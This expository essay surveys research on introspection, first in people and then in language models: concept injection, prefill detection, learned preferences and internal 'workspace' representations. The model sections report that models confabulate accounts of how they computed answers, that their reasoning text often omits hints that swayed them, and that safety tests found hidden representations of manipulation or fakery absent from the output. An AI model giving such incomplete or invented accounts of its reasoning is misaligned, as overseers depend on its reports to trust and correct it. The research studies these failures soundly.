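Researchers can now check an individual's account of her choices against what she consistently does. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) describes five studies in which people chose between options that differ in several ways, as rental homes do, and then said how they thought they had made their choices. The researchers used a computer model to infer each person's decision process from her choices, and compared the result with her description.

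A simple version of such a model gives each feature a weight. If a flat has features *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ (its rent, size and distance from work, say), its value to a particular person is

*V* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃,

and the higher the value of one flat compared with another, the more likely she is to choose it. Someone who often accepts a long journey to save a little rent must give rent a large weight. After enough choices, a researcher can estimate all of the weights and correlate them with the ones she reports. But not everyone chooses in this way. A person who simply takes the cheapest flat isn't weighing anything against the rent, and if the researchers assumed that she was, they might mark a true report as false. Morris and colleagues therefore allowed for a range of strategies.

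They found that people's accounts of their own choices were fairly accurate on average, and much more accurate than those of the job-file readers for three of their four ratings. The method also makes it harder to explain this accuracy by shared theories. An observer may know from common sense that rent matters to most people, but not that it matters more to Anna than to her sister. If both sisters correctly describe how much rent matters to them, they must be drawing on something more specific.

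But Anna may have known for years that she hates paying rent and simply repeated it, without introspecting. Nisbett and Wilson raised this problem about earlier studies in which stockbrokers and clinical psychologists described their own judgements with some success. They suggested asking people for their weights before the task as well as after it. Only an improvement between the two answers would show that people had learned something from making the choices. An even better test would be to give people new preferences without telling them and see whether they could report those. This is difficult with people, but researchers have tried it on language models.

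A student thesis by Farber (2026) had a less encouraging result. 471 people made 27 choices between pairs of foods that varied in nine features, and also ranked the features by importance. The feature they ranked first matched the one that seemed to matter most in their choices for only 12.9% of them. Guessing would produce about 11% if every feature were equally likely to come first. But 27 choices are very few for estimating how much each of nine features matters to one person. Even someone with perfect self-knowledge could fail to match an estimate that was mostly noise, so the result is evidence of poor self-knowledge only if the estimates were good.

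In *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* (2025), Adam Morris proposes that people miss some of their own mental processes because they are attending to something else, usually the thing they are choosing. Similarly, someone who is counting basketball passes may miss a gorilla that she could easily see if she looked for it. If Morris is right, many failures of self-knowledge are not permanent, and training people to attend to their own thinking should reduce them.

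Nisbett and Wilson had left room for this, admitting that to show that people could *never* be accurate, someone would have to interrupt the process as it happened, warn people to watch for it, and coach them in introspection. Morris acknowledges that the evidence for his proposal is still mostly indirect. Training might also improve people's reports without improving their introspection. Shoppers who are told about the stockings will start to mention position, but only because they have learned a better theory of how shoppers choose. Researchers could test for this by giving observers the same training. If the trained shoppers then explained their own choices better than the trained observers did, they would have learned to notice something. Some processes, such as whatever allows you to recognise a friend's face, may be beyond any training, for the same reason that no amount of listening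 reveals James's overtone.

### When to believe a reason

This suggests how the driver's husband should question her. He should ask soon, because she can report only what she still remembers. He should ask what was going through her mind rather than why she changed gear, since the first question is about things she may have attended to and the second invites her to theorize. He should also avoid suggesting an answer. Ericsson and Simon note that "yes" in reply to "Did you do it for this reason?" is weaker evidence than the same reason offered unprompted, because it is easy to say yes without remembering anything. He should expect her to report less about a routine gear change than about a junction where she had to stop and think.

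He should also consider whether he could have guessed her answer. Suppose he thinks beforehand that the bend and the sound of the engine are equally likely to have made her change down. If she would say "there was a bend" nine times out of ten whichever was the cause, her answer is no evidence, and his confidence in the bend should stay at 50%. But if she would wrongly blame the bend only three times in ten, her answer should raise his confidence to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. How often she is right doesn't settle whether she is reporting her reason, because if she nearly always changes down for bends, she could be right nearly every time by reciting a rule.

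A driver's answer is therefore often better evidence of what she was thinking when her husband couldn't have guessed it. Suppose she says, a moment after changing gear, that she was wondering whether the mechanic had really fixed second gear. She probably was wondering about it, because she is unlikely to have inferred that from common sense about drivers. But her husband may know as much as she does about whether that is why she moved the lever.

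## Can a language model report its own reasoning and control?

Researchers can examine a language model, a program that has learned from a huge amount of text to predict what comes next, in ways the driver's husband can't examine her. They can record every number the model computes, change some of them and rerun the same conversation, while he can't look inside her head or have her drive the same bend again with only the sound of the engine changed. Models also readily answer questions about their own thinking, but the text they learned from is full of people describing their thoughts, so a model would sound introspective whether or not it was introspecting. The experiments test what models can report, and none of them depends on whether models have conscious experience.

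### What the model has to go on

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token in the text so far, it computes a series of internal states, which are long lists of numbers, across dozens of layers. It stores results from these layers for use in later steps. When someone asks about an answer the model has just given, it can therefore draw on both the words and the stored results of processing them. Using the stored results might be introspection, but rereading the words isn't, because anyone could do that.

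These states are an odd kind of memory because the same model will compute practically the same states again if it processes the same text. Someone with the text and a copy of the model could therefore reconstruct them, so the model has privileged access to them only compared with someone who has just the text.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Some chat systems delete this text, along with the internal states computed for it, before the user's next message. If the user then asks "How did you get that?", the model still has its answer but can only reconstruct a likely method. The patient who chats under midazolam similarly cannot recall the conversation an hour later, though in the model's case engineers know exactly what was lost.

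Suppose a user asks a model to think of a number from 1 to 10, keep it to itself and say "ready". The user then asks, "Is it 7?" If the model chose a number in its reasoning text and the system has deleted that text, the choice is gone. If it wrote no reasoning, the stored states may contain a number, or there may be no number until the question prompts an answer. Researchers can restart the conversation many times and ask about a different number each time. If the model always settles on one number and answers truthfully, its probabilities of saying yes must add up to one:

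*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*₁₀ = 1.

In 2025 Jen-tse Huang and colleagues gave a test of this kind to seventeen models, whose answers were generally inconsistent. If a model's rates of saying yes to each of the ten numbers add up to well below one, it often denies every number, including any it might have chosen. But a total of one doesn't show that the model chose a number, because it would get the same total by saying yes at random one time in ten. A stricter test would save the model's states at "ready", ask all ten questions from that same point, and check that exactly one gets a yes. Researchers can't do this with a person, who would remember the earlier questions.

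### The stated method and the real one

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some pathways estimated the approximate total, while others computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1.

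This looks like the kind of confabulation Nisbett and Wilson described, since the model gave the explanation anybody would give. It may have treated the question as a request for *a* way to add the numbers. But it did the sum without writing down any steps, so it had none to reread, and its description evidently didn't come from the pathways that produced the answer.

The reasoning text that a model writes before answering can omit something that influenced the answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the suggested answer, they checked whether its reasoning text mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%.

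The experiment resembles Maier's two-cord experiment, in which people used a hint without mentioning it. But the hint was still in the model's context, so the model hadn't forgotten it in any ordinary sense. Leaving out an influence is also different from denying it. The result shows that reasoning text can omit something that changed the answer, even when the rest is a fair record of the working.

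These models are old by 2026 standards, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to newer ones. Later evidence suggests that the problem remains but doesn't give a comparable rate. Gurnee and colleagues mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Anthropic presented this work in July 2026 in *A global workspace in language models*. In some safety tests, the researchers found internal representations of "leverage", "manipulation" or "fake" that the model's output didn't make explicit. So what a model writes may still be an incomplete account of what it is computing.

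### Preferences that nobody described

Researchers can also ask a model about the reasons behind a series of choices. In 2025 Dillon Plunkett, Adam Morris and colleagues ran the test that is difficult to do with people. They gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, new preferences without telling the models what those preferences were.

The researchers invented 100 characters, each choosing among options, such as flats or refrigerators, that varied in five features. For each character they drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each feature, and used the weights to calculate which option the character would prefer. They then trained the models on 5,000 of these choices without showing them the weights. Afterwards the models made new choices in line with the weights. The weights implied by these choices correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 and 0.87.

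The researchers asked the models how much each feature mattered, using separate conversations so that the models couldn't look back at their choices. The models' answers correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. For versions without the training, which could only guess what such a character might want, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. When the researchers trained the models on examples of accurate answers, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75 for characters not used in that training. The models also became better at describing preferences the researchers hadn't given them.

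Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call this the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind. Common sense can't explain the result, because the weights were random. But the training may have stored a fact such as "this character dislikes high rent" alongside the tendency to choose cheap flats. The model would then be reciting a fact about itself, as Anna might when she says how much rent matters to her, rather than observing a decision. The study is good evidence that models can know their general reasons for choosing, but much weaker evidence about whether a model knows why it made one particular choice.

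Models may also be able to predict what they would do. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own answers to hypothetical questions, and found that these models did better than other models trained to predict the same answers. Nisbett and Wilson recommended this kind of comparison with observers. However, a model could succeed by working out what it would say and basing its prediction on that, as you might find out whether you can spell "rhythm" by spelling it. Siyuan Song and colleagues found that models are better at predicting other models that resemble them, and that after allowing for resemblance, a model had no further advantage in predicting itself.

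### A thought from outside

The experiments on reasons have to estimate what was going on inside the model. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) instead inserted a pattern he had chosen into the model's internal states. To find the pattern for "bread", he recorded a model's internal state just before it answered "Tell me about bread", then subtracted its average state for a hundred other words. He then added this pattern to the model's states during a different conversation, a method called *concept injection*. The text doesn't produce the injected pattern, so the model can't find out about it by reading.

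Lindsey told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its "mind" and would do so on half the trials. He then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. To succeed, the model had to say that it detected something and then name the right concept. The order matters because injecting a pattern for "bread" makes a model more likely to say "bread", and a model that had already said the word could infer from its own output that the concept had been injected.

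Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials, using the layer and injection strength that worked best. At low strengths the model tended not to detect the concept, and at high strengths it rambled about the concept or produced nonsense. When nothing was injected, none of the publicly released Claude models tested claimed to detect anything in 100 trials, so their false-alarm rate is probably below 3%.

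Lindsey tested whether an injection might just make the model more inclined to say yes. He injected the same patterns while asking questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and the model didn't say yes any more often. Another possibility was that the pattern pushed the model to talk about bread, and that claiming to detect a thought was the easiest way to bring it up. In another version, he therefore invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it had detected nothing, so it could talk about bread without claiming to detect a thought. The model still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

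The explanation beforehand seems to help a good deal. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", he found signs of awareness in two of 50 trials. In one failed trial with the full explanation, injecting "ocean" influenced what the model wrote but didn't enable it to report the influence. The model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean was calm.

Even in successful trials, Lindsey could check only whether the model had named the concept he injected. The model often added that the thought felt intrusive or unusually intense. He could not check how the thought felt, or whether it felt like anything, and he suspects that these details are embellishments.

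### Two conditions for introspection

Singh and colleagues think results like these show less than they seem to. They set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The first, *privileged access*, requires a report to depend on internal states in a way the input alone can't explain. The second, *second-order computation*, requires the report to come from a representation about another representation. "My answer was a guess" would express such a representation, because it is about how the answer was produced. Dienes and Perner relied on a similar distinction in their account of hypnosis.

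A system can meet the first condition without the second. Suppose a program prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number gets too large. Its report gives information that nobody could get from the input, and may be very accurate. But the program, like a smoke alarm, could do this without representing its own states as states. Lindsey had proposed a similar requirement and acknowledged that he hadn't shown directly that his models met it.

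According to Singh and colleagues, some earlier experiments fail even the first condition. In 2025 Li Ji-An and colleagues gave a model sentences such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried", each with a label calculated from the model's own internal states. After seeing examples, the model could often predict the labels of new sentences. But the labels came from a detector that the researchers had trained to separate wrong acts from harmless ones, so the model could do well by judging the acts without consulting its internal states.

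To test this, Singh and colleagues randomly shuffled the "wrong" and "harmless" labels before training the detector. The new detector still picked out a definite property of the model's states, but that property no longer matched anything obvious about the sentences. The model's accuracy dropped almost to what it would have scored by always giving the more common label. In another version, the labels were based on the main way the model's states varied. A simple classifier that saw only the initial encoding of the words did at least as well as the model in that version.

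They found the same problem in a study of conflicts between what a model had learned and what a prompt told it. When Google's Gemma-3-27B predicted which of three categories its internal response fell into, it was right 48% of the time. A classifier given only two names from the question, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 57% of the time.

The shuffled labels are a hard test, however. A person who knows she is angry couldn't report an arbitrary pattern in the firing of her neurons, even after seeing several hundred examples. So the model may still have access to its states despite failing. The failure shows only that its earlier success was no evidence of access, and Singh and colleagues claim no more than that.

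### Sushi in the prompt

Lindsey's experiment meets the first condition by design, but in his trials an injection and an unusual internal state always occurred together. Singh and colleagues therefore asked which of the two the models were detecting. They added trials without an injection, in which the prompt told the model, for example, that it was obsessed with sushi and must relate everything to it. They couldn't run these trials on Lindsey's models, so they used models whose internal states anyone can access.

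Gemma-3-27B reported an injection on 10.9% of real injection trials and never when nothing had happened, which resembles Lindsey's result. But it also wrongly reported one on 48.5% of the trials that had only the prompt.

This result counts less against the model than it may seem to, because the model could answer only that the researchers had injected a thought or that they hadn't. If a researcher had just told it to think constantly about sushi, it could reasonably say that the researcher had put a thought in its mind. Singh and colleagues therefore ran a version in which the model could also say that they had manipulated the prompt. With one wording of the question, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B answered as follows:

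| What the researchers did | Model said "nothing" | Model said "injection" | Model said "prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Changed the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

The model detected many of the injections but was nearly as likely to attribute them to a changed prompt. When it reported interference of either kind, it chose "injection" 52% of the time after a real injection and 38% of the time after a changed prompt, whereas a model that could tell the two apart would be close to 100% and 0%. The small difference is in the right direction but may be due to chance, since the results varied greatly from one concept to another.

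Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting that something is irregular, not that someone has altered their states. That seems right for the models they tested. But we would still say that a person had noticed a strange thought even if she didn't know where it came from. Singh and colleagues accept this, and they also accept that a model might pass their test without any second-order representation. We can learn from the test what the model's reports are about, but not how the model produces them.

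### An alarm with a default answer

To find out how models produce the reports, someone has to trace the computation. Macar and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), did this mainly in Gemma-3-27B. They describe a circuit with two stages:

1. Soon after the injection, a set of features, which are recurring patterns in the model's computation, respond to the disturbance. Different concepts activate different features in this set.
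2. These features suppress others in later layers that would otherwise make the model answer "No".

By default, the model denies having detected anything, but injecting a concept can switch off the denial. Later layers identify the concept using mostly separate machinery, so a model could notice an injection but name the wrong concept.

The circuit is more complicated than a single push towards "yes". If one direction in the model's states produced detection, reversing a pattern that the model detects should stop the model from detecting it. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model detected well and injected the difference between the two, then its reverse. The model detected both in 23.3% of the pairs.

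Training also affects whether a model reports an injection. Before Gemma was trained to act as an assistant, it reported one about 40% of the time, whether or not there had been one. OLMo-3.1-32B could first tell the difference after training on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. Assistants also learn to refuse some requests and to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the part of Gemma's internal states most closely linked to refusal, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Some failures to report an injection may therefore reflect a trained bias against saying yes, similar to the reluctance of Nartker's volunteers to say that they had noticed a shape.

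Macar and colleagues rightly consider the mechanism non-trivial. It also fits Singh's interpretation well, because an anomaly detector would probably have features that respond to many kinds of disturbance and cancel a default "No". Together, the two studies support the claim that models sometimes have access to a *state*, that of something being out of place in their processing. They don't show that a model represents that state as its own, and they don't concern anything the model did.

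### Did you mean to say that?

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to action-awareness. Whoever runs a model can write part of its reply, which is called *prefilling*. Lindsey showed models a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but prefilled the answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". He then asked whether they had said it on purpose or by accident. The models usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

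A model could reach this verdict by rereading the sentence and judging that nobody would think of bread, or by checking what it had been about to say. To find out which, Lindsey repeated the experiment but injected the pattern for "bread" while the model was processing the sentence, before the prefilled word. The model disowned the word less often, and sometimes made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting an unrelated concept didn't have the same effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the word had appeared. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1, though many other models showed it to some degree.

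So the model's verdict depends partly on its earlier state, not just on whether the word fits the sentence. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) supports this with a different method. The researchers told a model to answer a question and then report whether someone had prefilled the beginning of the answer. When the question was open-ended and the prefilled text was about a particular topic, the model reported the prefill. The researchers then replaced the stored results for the question with those from a question about that topic. The model's stored intent now matched the text, and it tended not to report the prefill. By creating a mismatch, they could also make the model report a prefill that had never happened.

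A model's stored prediction of its next word normally represents and guides what the model does next, so it is arguably a brief intention, whatever else a model may lack. But the injected "bread" did not guide the output, because Lindsey had written the word himself. The model reported the word as its own because its earlier state matched it. As in Wegner's experiments, producing a word and judging who produced it seem to be separate processes.

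Outside such experiments, a model may have easier ways to spot words that aren't its own. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that leading models could detect inserted or edited replies better than chance, including in realistic transcripts. But the models may have relied on superficial signs such as style or formatting, which an outside reader could also notice. To show that a model remembers what it intended, researchers need to keep the text the same and change only the stored state, as the injection experiment did.

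### Aquariums and sevens

Like the number test, Lindsey's experiment tested whether a model can hold something in mind without writing it down. He told models to copy out a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums, and compared their internal states during the copying with the pattern for that word. In every model he tested, the match was stronger on average when he told the model to think about the word than when he told it not to. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums worked much like an instruction, but mentioning that he did or didn't often think about them had little or no such effect. These are differences in how strongly a model represents a word, so they can't be converted into a success rate.

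Models also tended to represent the word somewhat even when told not to think about it. In Opus 4.1 this representation faded by the last layer, so it had no real effect on what the model wrote. This is evidence that a model can control an internal state, but not that it can report one, since nobody asked the model what it was thinking. The control is also fairly crude. A person trying to concentrate on aquariums will notice when her mind wanders and bring it back, and Lindsey's experiment doesn't show a model doing that.

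Gurnee and colleagues used a method that can show what a model is representing without their having to choose which words to look for. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated the direction of change in its internal state that, on average over a thousand texts, would make the model more likely to produce that word immediately or later. Comparing the model's current state with these directions gives a list of words it is disposed to produce, even if it never does. They use the term *J-space* for the part of the state that a small number of these directions can describe.

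They asked Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while working out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the list contained "arithmetic" in the earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". The model had apparently done the sum in two steps while writing about something else. When they told the model to ignore a topic, the topic appeared less often than when they told it to concentrate on the topic, but more often than when they didn't mention the topic. In one case, a model failed to suppress a forbidden thought and the word "damn" appeared on the list. This suggests that something in the model registered the failure, which is closer to control in our sense, though one word is weak evidence.

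The model's reports also seem to come from the J-space. When asked to think of a sport and name it, the model output "Soccer", but when the researchers swapped the directions for soccer and rugby in the J-space, it output "Rugby". They then divided the whole pattern for a concept into the part inside the J-space, which typically made up 6% or 7% of the pattern's variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part moved the new concept into the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

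Directions chosen for their effect on what a model says should be expected to affect what it says, as Gurnee and colleagues recognise. Their more interesting finding is that the model could still write fluently with its J-space suppressed, but had trouble with harder reasoning. If that finding holds, the same limited set of states is available for both speech and reasoning, which is much of what access consciousness means. They draw that comparison themselves, and take no position on subjective experience.

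Much of what guides the model is not in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage that had to continue with an adjective. Asked for the next word, the model chose "unacceptable", but "adjective" never appeared in the J-space among the words it was ready to say. Asked what part of speech should come next, the model had "adjective" there while it was still reading the passage. It followed the rule in both cases, but the rule was available to report only when the question called for it. If asked afterwards why it wrote "unacceptable", the model could correctly answer that the sentence needed an adjective, but it might have worked that out from the sentence, as any reader could.
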